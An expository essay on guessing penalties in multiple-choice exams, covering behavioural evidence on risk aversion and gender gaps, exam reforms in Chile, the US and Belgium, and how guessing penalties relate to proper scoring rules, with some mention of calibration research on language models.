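Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. The theory also predicts that people will guess too much in some situations. People judge a result against a reference point, such as the grade they expected, and each further point gained or lost matters less to them than the one before. This makes them cautious when they stand to gain, but willing to gamble when every outcome looks like a loss.

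In three experiments reported in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* (2002), Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher described hypothetical tests and asked people how certain they would need to be before answering a question. People were more willing to guess when they expected a low grade or when the scoring rule presented the possible results as losses. The last experiment found the same effects with a task that resembled a real test, which is reassuring because people may not know how cautious they would be in an actual exam.

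The exam that Karle and colleagues studied can show how wording alone might do this. An examiner could describe its scoring in two ways:

| Result | As a gain from zero | As a loss from full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +3 | 0 |
| Blank | +1 | −2 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −3 |

Suppose a student feels gains and losses in proportion to their square roots. In the version with gains, a blank feels worth 1 and a right answer 1.73, so the student needs to be at least 1/1.73, or 58%, sure before answering. In the version with losses, a blank feels like losing 1.41 and a wrong answer like losing 1.73. Answering feels better if the chance of being wrong is below 1.41/1.73, or 82%, so the student needs only 18% confidence. Square roots exaggerate the effect. With a power of 0.88 instead of 0.5, the student needs 38% confidence in the first version and 30% in the second.

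The prospect of losses makes people guess in this case but skip in the result on loss aversion because the reference point differs. Students who see a blank as no change can avoid a loss by skipping, but skipping offers no safety to those who already see a blank as a loss. This may be why, in the Johannesburg experiment by Romm, Schoer and Kika, the students who started furthest below the bonus mark guessed the most, although they had almost no chance of reaching it.

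Evidence from real courses supports this theory less well. Baldiga reports a field experiment by Michał Krawczyk, who presented a microeconomics question to some students as a chance to gain and to others as a chance to lose, and found no difference in how many answered. Karle and colleagues also considered whether students might judge the exam by their total score instead of question by question. If so, loss-averse students below their target should have answered more questions than others, but the data did not fit this prediction.

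### The Turkish university entrance exam

Akyol and colleagues estimated attitudes to risk from scores on the Turkish entrance exam, without seeing anyone's answers to individual questions. This was possible because the penalty makes some scores much more common than others. On a test of 45 five-option questions with a penalty of a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, a candidate who answers everything can only score 45, 43.75, 42.5 and so on. Leaving one question blank changes the possible scores to 44, 42.75, 41.5 and so on. If many candidates have scores from the first set, many of them must have answered every question. The economists used the sizes of the peaks in the score distribution to estimate how confident candidates had to be before they would answer.

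The cutoffs, meaning how sure people had to be before they answered, were only slightly above the 20% that maximises the expected score. According to VoxEU, an able man would answer if he was at least about 26% sure, and an able woman if she was at least about 27% sure. Women had higher cutoffs than men at every level of ability, and the cutoff rose with ability for both sexes.

A difference this small hardly affects scores, since a candidate with a slightly higher cutoff loses very few points. When the economists simulated the exam with different penalties, the proportion of men among the top scorers barely changed.

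These candidates look far less cautious than Baldiga's participants, who skipped questions they later said they were more than 50% sure of. Candidates preparing for an exam that decides their university place may well learn to answer whenever they have an inkling, though the study doesn't test this. The Turkish result is still hard to reconcile with Daniel Tannenbaum's study of the 2001 mathematics SAT, which Baldiga cites. The American SAT was just as important to its candidates and had the same penalty and number of options, yet Tannenbaum concluded that differences in skipping, which he attributed mainly to risk aversion, could explain up to 40% of the gender gap in scores.

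The Turkish cutoffs also can't separate risk aversion from low confidence. Someone who answers when they feel at least 20% sure, but feels 20% sure when the actual chance of being right is 27%, will skip the same questions as someone who judges the chances correctly but answers only when the chance is at least 27%. In the model, both count as risk aversion.

*Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, another study of Turkish admissions data, suggests that confidence does play a part. Women skipped significantly more questions than men only in the quantitative track, one of several that Turkish students can follow. Within that track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, but in literature men skipped more. If women simply disliked risk more than men, we would expect them to skip more in literature too. However, the effective penalty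 for guessing also varied between sections, so confidence may not be the whole explanation.

### When the penalty goes away

Until 2015, Chile's university entrance exam was scored like the Turkish one, with five options per question and a quarter-point deduction for each wrong answer. Chile then abolished the deduction, and Coffman and Klinowski studied the effects in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020). Women had skipped many more questions than men, and removing the deduction reduced this difference. It also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

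This is strong evidence that the penalty caused much of the difference in skipping in a real, high-stakes exam. But the evidence doesn't establish why, because removing a penalty makes answering safe for risk-averse people, makes confidence irrelevant, and makes the rule easier to understand, all at the same time.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, used about 10,000 mathematics tests to compare the same people under two rules. Wrong answers always scored 0. Blanks scored 0 on half of the questions and earned a point on the other half. Women left more blanks than men when blanks earned a point, and this lowered their scores. As in Chile, the effect was stronger among high-ability participants. Because each person faced both rules, a difference in overall knowledge between the sexes can't easily explain the result. The result also fits the loss-aversion example,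 since the rule rewarded skipping and never took away a point.

Other exams have produced no such harm. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, gave more than 500 microeconomics students in Spain a final exam with penalties on only one part, and randomly varied which questions carried the penalty. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected how many questions students answered but not their overall scores.

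Karle and colleagues suggest an explanation for this. If students underestimate how hard the questions are, they will be wrong more often than they expect, and skipping will lower their scores only slightly or even raise them. An overconfident student who is risk-averse may therefore come closer to the best strategy than one who is bold. Risk aversion does more harm when combined with underconfidence, because both lead students to skip questions they would gain on average by answering. Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *Cutoff Point in Multiple Choice Examinations*, give the example of a student who answers only when she feels more than 60% sure, but is right 70% of the time when she feels 60% sure.

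At the University of Sussex, 900 students took five quizzes with four options per question, which gave 5 marks for a right answer and deducted 2 for a wrong one. Madotto's *Guessing and Gender Bias in Multiple-Choice Quizzes with Negative Marking* found no significant difference between men and women in scores or in the number of questions left blank in four of the five quizzes. Students mostly skipped only one or two questions out of 20.

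In the remaining quiz, women averaged 47.5 marks and men 59.5. Women left an average of 3 questions blank and men 1.5, though this difference was only weakly significant. The extra blanks can't explain the whole 12-mark gap, because 1.5 more correct answers would have added only 7.5 marks. Students also seemed least sure of their answers on this quiz, since their wrong answers were spread most evenly over the options. Madotto suggests that attitudes to risk matter only when students are very uncertain. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from one quiz with 34 women, and Madotto inferred students' gender from their names.

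In two engineering exams in Leuven, students instead crossed out the options they thought were wrong and could earn part of a mark for partial knowledge. *Assessing engineering students with multiple-choice exams* (De Laet, Vanderoost et al., 2016) reports that women left 17.5% of questions blank in electrical networks and men 20%. In philosophy, both left about 5% blank. Exam scores did not differ significantly by gender either. These results are limited evidence about ordinary penalties, because students who can get credit for narrowing the answer to two options have less reason to leave a question blank.

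### Blanks when a wrong answer costs nothing

If wrong answers and blanks both score zero, neither risk aversion nor low confidence gives a reason to skip. Yet some people still do.

Franco and Gomez-Ruiz (2024), in *Bridging the Gender Gap in Exam Performance through Nudges and Stress Reframing*, studied 4,658 applicants to a coding course in Uruguay. The entrance exam had 64 questions and no penalty. Just before the first question, some applicants, chosen at random, saw a short message stating that "incorrect answers do not subtract points" and encouraging them to complete as many questions as they could. Women who saw it left fewer blanks, and their scores rose by 0.08 standard deviations. Men's scores did not change, perhaps because they were already answering most of the questions.

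The result suggests that some women had been skipping questions because they didn't know the rule or had forgotten it. But the message also urged people to try harder, so the result could instead reflect greater effort or encouragement. Another group saw the same message plus a text describing stress as the body preparing to perform well, and later a prompt to do a 30-second relaxation exercise. Women's scores in this group rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and the share of the exam they completed rose by 5.5 percentage points from a baseline of 83%. They were no less accurate on the questions they attempted. Stress or discouragement may therefore also have led women to leave some questions blank.

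A clear explanation of the rule was enough to get nearly all of Baldiga's participants to answer every question when there was no penalty. But she reports that in Gershon Ben-Shakhar and Yakov Sinai's 1991 study of high school students in Jerusalem, girls skipped more questions than boys even when wrong answers carried no penalty and the instructions told everyone to guess if unsure. She suggests that some people may mind giving a wrong answer more than missing a right one, regardless of the marks, and that this may differ between men and women, though her experiment could not test this.

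## Do penalties make exam scores more accurate or fairer?

A guessing penalty can make scores more accurate by discouraging blind guesses, some of which would have been lucky. It can also make them less fair, because a bold student and a cautious one with the same knowledge may get different scores.

Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, has two terms that help to separate these effects. Reliability is the consistency of scores. An exam is reliable if the same people would get almost the same results on an equivalent exam a week later. Psychometricians express it as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than chance. If the variance is 100 and chance accounts for 20 of it, the reliability is 0.8. Validity is the extent to which scores reflect what the examiner wants to measure, such as knowledge of chemistry, or predict what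 the examiner wants to predict, such as success at university.

Luck lowers both the reliability and the validity of exam scores. Caution can lower validity without lowering reliability, because it can be a stable trait. A timid student who leaves blanks in every exam gets a consistently low score that measures their knowledge less accurately. A penalty that reduces lucky guesses but encourages caution could therefore raise reliability without improving validity.

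### Luck on short and long exams

Suppose a stronger student knows 60% of the answers on a four-option exam and a weaker student knows 50%. Both guess blindly on the rest, and the examiner uses number-right scoring. The table shows how often the weaker student ties or beats the stronger one by luck. The second column is the standard deviation of the stronger student's score, a measure of how far luck typically moves it.

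| Questions | Typical effect of luck, as a share of full marks | Weaker student scores higher | They tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7% | 16% | 26% |
| 40 | 4.3% | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 3% | 2% |

On the ten-question exam, the stronger student scores higher only 58% of the time. Under formula scoring, the stronger student would always score higher if both students left blank every question they didn't know the answer to.

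Suppose two students have identical knowledge. Each knows 60% of the answers and can rule out one option on every other question. Under formula scoring, the bold student guesses and gains an average of 1/9 of a point per guess, while the cautious student leaves blanks. The bold student's average lead is 0.44 points on ten questions and 4.4 points on a hundred, which is 4.4% of full marks in both cases. A longer exam therefore doesn't shrink the advantage that penalties give the bold student, although it does reduce the effect of luck, which penalties are meant to address.

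### Comparisons on real exams

If nobody leaves a blank, formula scores can be converted directly to number-right scores, so both methods rank everyone identically. Frary notes that the same conversion holds on average even when people leave blanks, provided that they answer everything under number-right scoring and guess at least whenever they can rule out an option under formula scoring. At best, formula scoring therefore gives the same information about ability as number-right scoring, with less luck mixed in.

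According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, Lord considered this reduction in luck in 1975 and concluded that formula scores are more reliable whenever there are any blanks, as long as people skip only questions on which they would guess blindly. Researchers can check this condition by asking people to answer the questions they skipped. If those answers are right more often than blind guesses would be, people were skipping questions they knew something about.

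Studies conflict on whether people would beat chance on the questions they skip. Frary reports that in a 1977 experiment he ran with Lawrence Cross, people did beat chance on those questions, and the points they gained were related to personality. Also in 1977, Glenn Rowley and Ross Traub found that people could beat chance even on questions about which they believed they knew nothing. William Angoff and William Schrader compared large equivalent groups in 1984 and saw no reason to think that people would beat chance on the questions they had left blank. Two years later, Mark Albanese reanalysed their data and estimated above-chance success in one phase of the study. In Baldiga's later experiment, people also beat chance on the questions they had skipped.

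People who would get 27% of their skipped four-option questions right, instead of the 25% expected by chance, lose on average less than 0.03 points per blank. But Rowley and Traub argued that the average loss isn't all that matters. If even a few people misjudge their own ignorance, the penalty puts them at an unfair disadvantage, and the scores partly measure something the examiner didn't intend.

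Frary concluded that research up to 1988 had not consistently shown formula scoring to be better or worse, and that its benefits and harms were generally minimal. He suggests two reasons. If few students are totally ignorant about a question, few have any reason to leave it blank, so students guess about as much under either rule. Students may also ignore the advice not to guess blindly. Either way, there are few blanks, so the two methods give nearly the same ranking. In a simulation of moderately difficult tests without time pressure, published in 1982, Frary also found no discernible advantage for formula scoring in reliability or validity.

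He did think formula scoring might help where many people can't eliminate even one option on many questions. One such case is a test of speed that most people don't finish. Under number-right scoring, a sensible person fills in the remaining answers at random just before time runs out. If 40 four-option questions remain, that adds about 10 points, give or take 3. Another case is a very hard test with a low pass mark, such as some teacher certification tests. He considered formula scoring inappropriate for most classroom tests, since students who have been taught the material seldom know nothing about it.

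The penalty also takes up time, because some students agonise over whether they know enough to answer. They may then not reach the last questions, which they could have answered at least partly from knowledge. Frary therefore wanted examiners to check how often this happens before using formula scoring repeatedly, and to drop formula scoring if it didn't meaningfully improve reliability and validity.

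In 2013, Lesage, Valcke and Sabbe reviewed the scoring methods used in higher education. According to the University of Antwerp's summary for its lecturers, they found that 50 years of research had not produced enough evidence to choose a satisfactory way of dealing with guessing. They also pointed out that unclear questions, faulty answer keys and too few questions harm reliability just as much. Fixing those faults may often improve an exam more than any correction for guessing.

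### Simulations of the best penalty

In a simulation, researchers give each imaginary student an ability, so they can measure how closely the exam score matches it. They can't do this directly with a real exam, because nobody knows exactly how much each student knows. Simulations also let researchers try penalties that no examiner has used. The results depend on how realistic the imaginary students are.

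Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, based their simulations on item response theory, a family of models in which the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest version, a student of ability a knows the answer to a question of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Espinosa and Gardeazabal added a decision about whether to answer, which each student makes optimally given their knowledge and attitude to risk.

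They found that the best penalty was relatively high. It did discriminate against risk-averse students, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevented. The students who lost out were mainly those with little knowledge. The economists repeated the analysis under several other assumptions:

- students either knew an answer or didn't, or had partial knowledge
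- the examiner converted raw scores to a final scale in different ways
- risk aversion was related to knowledge
- the exam had a pass mark.

The conclusion held in every case. They also found that an exam works best when its average difficulty is close to the students' average knowledge and the questions vary widely in difficulty. A question that everyone or no one can answer doesn't distinguish between students.

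Akyol and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model fitted to the Turkish university entrance exam. According to VoxEU, raising the penalty from a quarter of a point to a full point would improve accuracy about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 to 70 questions. That would reduce random error by about 20% if the error shrinks with the square root of the exam's length, as it does in the table above. Removing the penalty would lower the average ability of the top scorers. The economists thought this supported negative marking, because differences in risk-taking had little effect on scores.

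This is also a simulation, though it starts from real exam results. The candidates faced only the quarter-point penalty. A full-point penalty would raise the break-even confidence from 20% to 50%, so they would face decisions that the data don't record. The simulation also assumes that candidates judge their chances of being right accurately, so it can't show how many would lose far more points under the heavier penalty because they were overconfident.

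Budescu and Bo (2015) came to the opposite conclusion. They too used item response theory, but they modelled test-takers with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains. Any penalty harmed these test-takers, especially the risk-averse and loss-averse ones. Penalties were also bad for the examiner, because heavier ones increased the bias, variance and skewness of the estimated scores. The higher variance isn't necessarily a fault, because a penalty increases the gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1 point to 1 + L and so can spread scores out without changing anyone's rank. The bias is more serious, because a student who skips too many questions gets a score that understates their ability.

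In *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests*, Direr (2025) treated scoring as a statistical estimation problem. The examiner chooses the marks for wrong answers and blanks together to minimise the average squared difference between a student's score and ability. The best marks depend on the length of the exam. The examiner should give some credit for a blank on a short exam, to encourage the weakest students to skip questions, but a negative mark on a very long one, to encourage everyone to answer.

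Leaving a question blank removes luck but also hides partial knowledge. If one student can narrow each of a set of four-option questions to two options and another has no idea about any of them, they score the same on those questions by leaving them all blank. If both guess, the better-informed student gets more right 52% of the time with two questions, 83% of the time with ten, and almost always with a hundred, because luck averages out over many questions.

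Neither of the standard methods chooses the mark for a blank in this way. Direr's *How to score a multiple choice test?*, a summary for the Paris School of Economics, reports simulations in which an examiner using either method would need about 30% more questions on average to match the accuracy of the efficient rule, or 52 questions instead of 40. Number-right scoring encourages everyone to answer, which is efficient only on exams of more than about 80 questions. The two standard methods had similar measurement errors, which fits Frary's finding that switching between them makes little difference on real exams.

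Loss aversion made scores worse in Budescu and Bo's model but generally made them more accurate in Direr's. In Direr's model, loss-averse students skip more questions on their own, so the examiner doesn't have to offer as much credit for blanks. The results may differ partly because the examiner can't always correct for caution. Well-chosen marks can allow for it if all students are equally cautious, but no single set of marks can correct every score if some students are much more cautious than others.

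*Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* notes that researchers with similar models have sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the best penalty. All the arguments here for heavier penalties come from simulations. They make a good case that the formula-scoring penalty isn't the ideal one, since it was designed to make blind guesses worth zero and not to make scores as accurate as possible. But before adopting a much heavier penalty, an examiner would need to know how real students respond to it.

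### Why exam bodies dropped penalties

When the College Board announced in 2014 that the SAT would stop deducting points for wrong answers, its reasons had more to do with strategy and coaching than with measurement error. Education Week (2014) reported that the change was meant to take some of the strategy out of test-taking. David Coleman, the College Board's president, said families found admission tests mysterious and a source of "unproductive anxiety", and he criticised costly test preparation. The Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014) quoted officials who wanted to get away from any advantage students gained from expensive private tutoring, though this was an aim of the whole redesign.

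Tutoring can make penalised scores less valid, because a student whose tutor has explained when to guess will outscore an equally able student who thinks guessing is always a mistake. Number-right scoring doesn't remove this advantage completely, since some people still lose marks by leaving blanks, but "answer everything" is much easier to teach than a rule about probabilities.

The College Board also had a commercial reason to make its test more attractive. Education Week noted that the rival ACT had overtaken the SAT two years earlier, and that 1.8 million students in the class of 2013 took the ACT, compared with 1.7 million for the SAT.

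College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) set the goal of maintaining, and ideally improving, the test's ability to predict success at college. Comparing the old and new SAT can't isolate how dropping the penalty affected that ability, because the College Board also changed the content, made the essay optional and cut the number of answer options at the same time. Chile's reform provides better evidence about fairness. The gender gap narrowed afterwards, but that doesn't establish that the scores became more accurate.

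### Raising the pass mark instead

Some universities in Belgium have replaced the penalty with a higher pass mark. The University of Antwerp's *Quality multiple-choice exams without correction for guessing* (2021) asked lecturers to make this change from the 2021–22 academic year. Its main reasons were that penalties made even good students reluctant to answer unless they were completely sure, and encouraged students to devise answering strategies unrelated to the course.

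To set the new pass mark, the university assumes that a student who knows half the answers should just pass. On a 40-question exam with four options per question, blind guessing would get 10 right on average. The student must then get half of the other 30, which makes the pass mark 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. With C options per question, the pass mark is (C + 1)/(2C), which gives 67% for three options and 60% for five.

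Scores need some adjustment because the same knowledge produces different scores under different rules. Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 scoring rules in 258 publications. On five-option questions, someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would average 60% under number-right scoring and 50% under formula scoring. The same person would average 92% under the most generous of the 21 rules, which gives most of a point even for wrong answers.

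Antwerp also converts scores so that the new pass mark corresponds to the usual 50%. For someone who answers every question, this conversion gives the same result as formula scoring, apart from rounding. With 30 right out of 40, the converted score is (75 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 66.7%. The formula score is 30 − 10/3 = 26.67 points, which is also 66.7% of 40. The two systems differ only in how they treat blanks. Antwerp's system scores a blank the same as a wrong answer, so students have no reason to leave a question blank.

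Replacing the penalty with a higher pass mark removes the disadvantage for cautious students but brings back the luck of blind guessing. A student who knows exactly 20 of the 40 answers is certain to pass the formula-scored exam if they leave the rest blank. With the higher pass mark, the same student must guess at least 5 of the other 20 correctly, and has only a 59% chance of doing so. KU Leuven, another Belgian university, rejected the higher pass mark because it encourages students to guess even when they have no idea of the answer. It began testing the system in which students mark options as possible or impossible.

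Ghent University switched to the higher pass mark in 2015. Antwerp reports that the pass rate stayed the same, while more students scored above 14 out of 20. We would expect this if the penalty had been holding back good students who skipped questions they could have answered. But extra luck would also push some students above 14, and comparing different years can't separate the two explanations. The unchanged pass rate is some evidence that ending the penalty didn't let many lucky guessers through, but it doesn't show whether the right students passed.

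Antwerp kept penalties for one purpose. A lecturer may deduct marks for an option so wrong that choosing it in real life could cause a serious accident or a death. This is allowed on no more than a fifth of the questions, and for only one option in each. The deduction is meant to mark these errors as worse than other errors and worse than admitting ignorance, not to correct for luck.

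## How are guessing penalties related to proper scoring rules?

Under a guessing penalty, an examiner can learn only whether a test-taker's confidence is above or below the break-even level, t. With a penalty of 1 point, t is 50%, so someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure should both answer, and if both are right, they get the same score. Changing the penalty changes t, but the examiner still can't tell how far above or below t someone's confidence is.

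People with nearly the same knowledge can also get very different scores. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes two students facing a question with two options. One thinks the first option is 51% likely to be correct, and the other 49%. They choose different options, so one gets full marks and the other gets none.

An examiner can learn more by asking for a confidence figure with each answer and basing the score on both, as some university courses do. The difficulty is finding a scoring formula that gives people no reason to exaggerate or understate their confidence.

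### Rules that reward honesty

Let p be a test-taker's real confidence that their answer is right, and r the confidence they report. A scoring rule consists of two formulas, f(r) for the score if the answer is right and g(r) for the score if it is wrong. The expected score is

p × f(r) + (1 − p) × g(r).

The rule is proper if, whatever p is, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

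A single guessing penalty is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose the threshold t is 50% and the examiner treats any report above 50% as a decision to answer. A person who is 60% sure then gets the same score whether they report 60% or 99%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that a score based on one threshold can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of it.

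The simplest rule that uses the whole report is linear, with a score of r for a right answer and 1 − r for a wrong one. It isn't proper. Someone who is 60% sure and says so expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, but would expect 0.6 points after claiming to be certain. In general, the expected score is

(1 − p) + r(2p − 1),

which rises with r whenever p is above 1/2 and falls whenever p is below it. The best report is therefore always 1 or 0, except at exactly 1/2, where every report does equally well.

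Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, shows that linear scoring can favour absurd probabilities over sensible ones. Someone will draw a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. A sensible person gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so their errors add up to 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ball comes out. A person who gives every colour a probability of 0 has a total error of only 1, although they have in effect ruled out every possible result.

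Squaring the errors solves the problem. The Brier rule, also called the quadratic rule, takes its name from Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The loss is (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong, and lower losses are better. The expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r = p. The second doesn't depend on r, so a person can reduce it only by learning more about the question. The Brier rule is therefore strictly proper. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) show that the square is the only power of the error that gives a proper rule.

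The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln r for a right answer and ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. Both are negative or zero, and a score closer to zero is better. The slope of the expected score, as r changes, is

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r)/(r(1 − r)).

This is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected score has a single peak at r = p. If p is exactly 0 or 1, only one of the two logarithms contributes to the expected score, and it is largest at r = p. The logarithmic rule is therefore strictly proper too.

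### Averaging over many penalties

Someone who reports 70% confidence in an answer would give it under any guessing penalty with a confidence threshold below 70%, and leave a blank under any with a threshold above 70%. An examiner can therefore collect answers and confidences first and choose the threshold afterwards.

Suppose the examiner picks the threshold t at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If r is above t, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. Otherwise, the answer counts as a blank and scores 0. This is the usual guessing penalty with every score multiplied by 1 − t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) uses this scale to test and train language models. At a threshold of 85%, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is p(1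 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

To find the average score for a report of r, add up the scores at all the thresholds below r:

- if the answer is right, the integral of 1 − t from 0 to r, which is r − r²/2
- if the answer is wrong, the integral of −t from 0 to r, which is −r²/2.

A report of 60% therefore earns 0.42 points on average if the answer is right and loses 0.18 if it is wrong.

Averaging guessing penalties over all thresholds, as above, gives exactly half of a score based on the Brier rule. That score is 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss, which comes to 1 − (1 − r)² = 2r − r² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the full Brier-based score in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* and use it as a training reward.

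Honest reporting is optimal here as well. The expected score is

pr − r²/2 = p²/2 − (r − p)²/2,

which is highest when r = p. The reason is easy to see from the individual thresholds. If someone who is 70% sure reports 90%, nothing changes at thresholds below 70% or above 90%. Between the two, they now answer when they should have left a blank. At a threshold of 80%, for instance, they lose an average of 0.1 points. Over all thresholds, the exaggeration costs 0.02 points. Reporting 50% also costs 0.02 points, because they then leave blanks at thresholds where answering would have gained points on average.

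The correctness part matters if people can choose which answer to give. Under the Brier rule alone, someone can deliberately give a wrong answer, report a confidence of 0, and get the best possible loss, 0. Under the averaged guessing penalty, this strategy scores 0, while an honest attempt has an expected score of p²/2, where p is the chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a proper rule never rewards such deliberate mistakes if a right answer reported with almost no confidence scores at least as much as a wrong one.

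### Why the choice of scale matters

The usual guessing penalty gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. At any single threshold, this leads to the same decisions as the scale with 1 − t and −t. Averaged over all thresholds, however, it produces a different rule:

- if the answer is right, r
- if the answer is wrong, r + ln(1 − r).

The expected score is r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope is (p − r)/(1 − r), so the expected score is still highest when r = p. On the first scale, a wrong answer reported with certainty loses half a point, but here the possible loss has no limit. A wrong answer reported at 60% confidence loses 0.32 points, at 99% it loses 3.62, and at 100% the loss is infinite.

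*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses this second rule to evaluate how well language models judge their own answers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 11.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems right and averaged −5.06 points. It would have got about the same score by reporting 99.9% confidence in every wrong answer. Under the first rule, no model can average below −0.5.

The two results differ because the scale determines how much each threshold counts in the average. Moving from the first scale to the second divides every score by 1 − t, which doubles scores at a threshold of 50% but multiplies them by 10 at 90% and by 100 at 99%. The highest thresholds, where only very confident people answer, therefore affect the average far more on the second scale.

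This also changes how many points different misreports lose. Someone who is 70% sure loses 0.02 points on average by reporting either 90% or 50% on the first scale. On the second, they lose 0.13 points by reporting 90% and 0.05 by reporting 50%. The result of giving every threshold equal weight therefore depends on what a right answer is worth at each threshold, so equal weighting is not a neutral choice.

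### Schervish's theorem

Other weights give other proper rules, and Mark Schervish proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that this method covers essentially all of them. His way of comparing forecasters includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions as special cases. Shuford and Massengill, who drew the triangle diagram of guessing decisions, had proved a version for smooth rules in 1966, with Arthur Albert.

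The proof for smooth rules is short. If honesty is the best strategy, the slope of the expected score must be zero at r = p:

p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0.

It follows that f′(p)/(1 − p) equals −g′(p)/p. Call this shared value w(p). Then, at every threshold t,

f′(t) = w(t) × (1 − t) and g′(t) = w(t) × (−t).

Under a smooth proper rule, as the reported confidence rises past t, the score for a right answer grows in proportion to 1 − t and the score for a wrong answer falls in proportion to t. These changes equal the scores for answering under a guessing penalty with threshold t, multiplied by a weight w(t). Any smooth proper rule is therefore a weighted sum of guessing penalties, plus a fixed amount for a right answer and another for a wrong one.

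The slope of the expected score at any report r is w(r) × (p − r), where p is the person's real confidence and w(r) is the weight on threshold r. A negative weight would reward people for moving away from their real confidence, so a proper rule can't have one. If the weights are zero over some range of thresholds, someone whose confidence is in that range can report any other value in it without lowering their expected score. A strictly proper rule therefore needs some weight in every range, however narrow.

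The table shows how much weight four strictly proper rules give to different thresholds, relative to the weight each gives to a threshold of 50%. The spherical rule, which Levinstein also discusses, gives r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) for a right answer and (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) for a wrong one.

| Rule | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
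| Logarithmic | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| BAS: r if right, r + ln(1 − r) if wrong | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

Schervish's theorem shows that the Brier and logarithmic rules can both be derived from practical decisions, although Wu and colleagues, in the *BAS* paper, list such a derivation as an advantage of BAS over these rules. BAS differs from them in putting heavy weight on high thresholds.

Pruss (2026) writes in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules* that Schervish's single-integral version of the theorem requires the scores to be left-continuous, meaning that they don't jump as the report approaches a value from below. Rules without this property need a countable sum of integrals. Pruss gives a formula that doesn't assume continuity. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains that the theorem's other conditions exclude rules with an infinite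 loss for every report and rules that suddenly jump to infinity at 0 or 1. All these conditions allow the logarithmic rule, whose loss grows without limit but doesn't jump.

Levinstein uses the theorem to interpret scoring rules as descriptions of the decisions people expect to face. In one example, Alice loses 2 units if she carries an umbrella on a dry day and 3 if she is caught in the rain without one, so she should carry it if she thinks rain is more than 40% likely. A test-taker with a guessing penalty of 2/3 has the same threshold for answering. If Alice doesn't know which decisions her forecast will affect, she can weight each threshold by how likely she is to face it and how much would be at stake. The Brier rule suits someone who considers every threshold equally important, while the logarithmic rule suits someone whose important decisions depend on very high or very low probabilities,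 such as whether to insure a house against fire.

### Rare confident errors

The Brier and logarithmic rules can rank different people first when people make a few mistakes with great confidence. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cai each answer 100 questions, and each reports a single confidence level for all their answers.

| | Reported confidence | Right answers | Average Brier loss | Average logarithmic loss |
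|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 97% | 97 | 0.029 | 0.135 |
| Ben | 99.99% | 98 | 0.020 | 0.184 |
| Cai | 100% | 99 | 0.010 | infinite |

The Brier rule ranks Cai first and Ana last, and the logarithmic rule reverses the order. Ana is perfectly calibrated. Ben claims to make one mistake in 10,000 answers but makes one in 50. Under the Brier rule, this overconfidence worsens his score by only 0.0004 per question, and he more than makes up for it by getting one more answer right than Ana.

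The Brier and logarithmic rules disagree about Ana and Ben because they weight thresholds differently. At thresholds below 97%, both answer, and Ben does better because he makes fewer mistakes. At thresholds between about 98% and 99.99%, Ana leaves blanks while Ben answers and loses points on average. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, so this narrow range has little effect on the total, but the logarithmic rule weights it heavily enough to outweigh all the rest.

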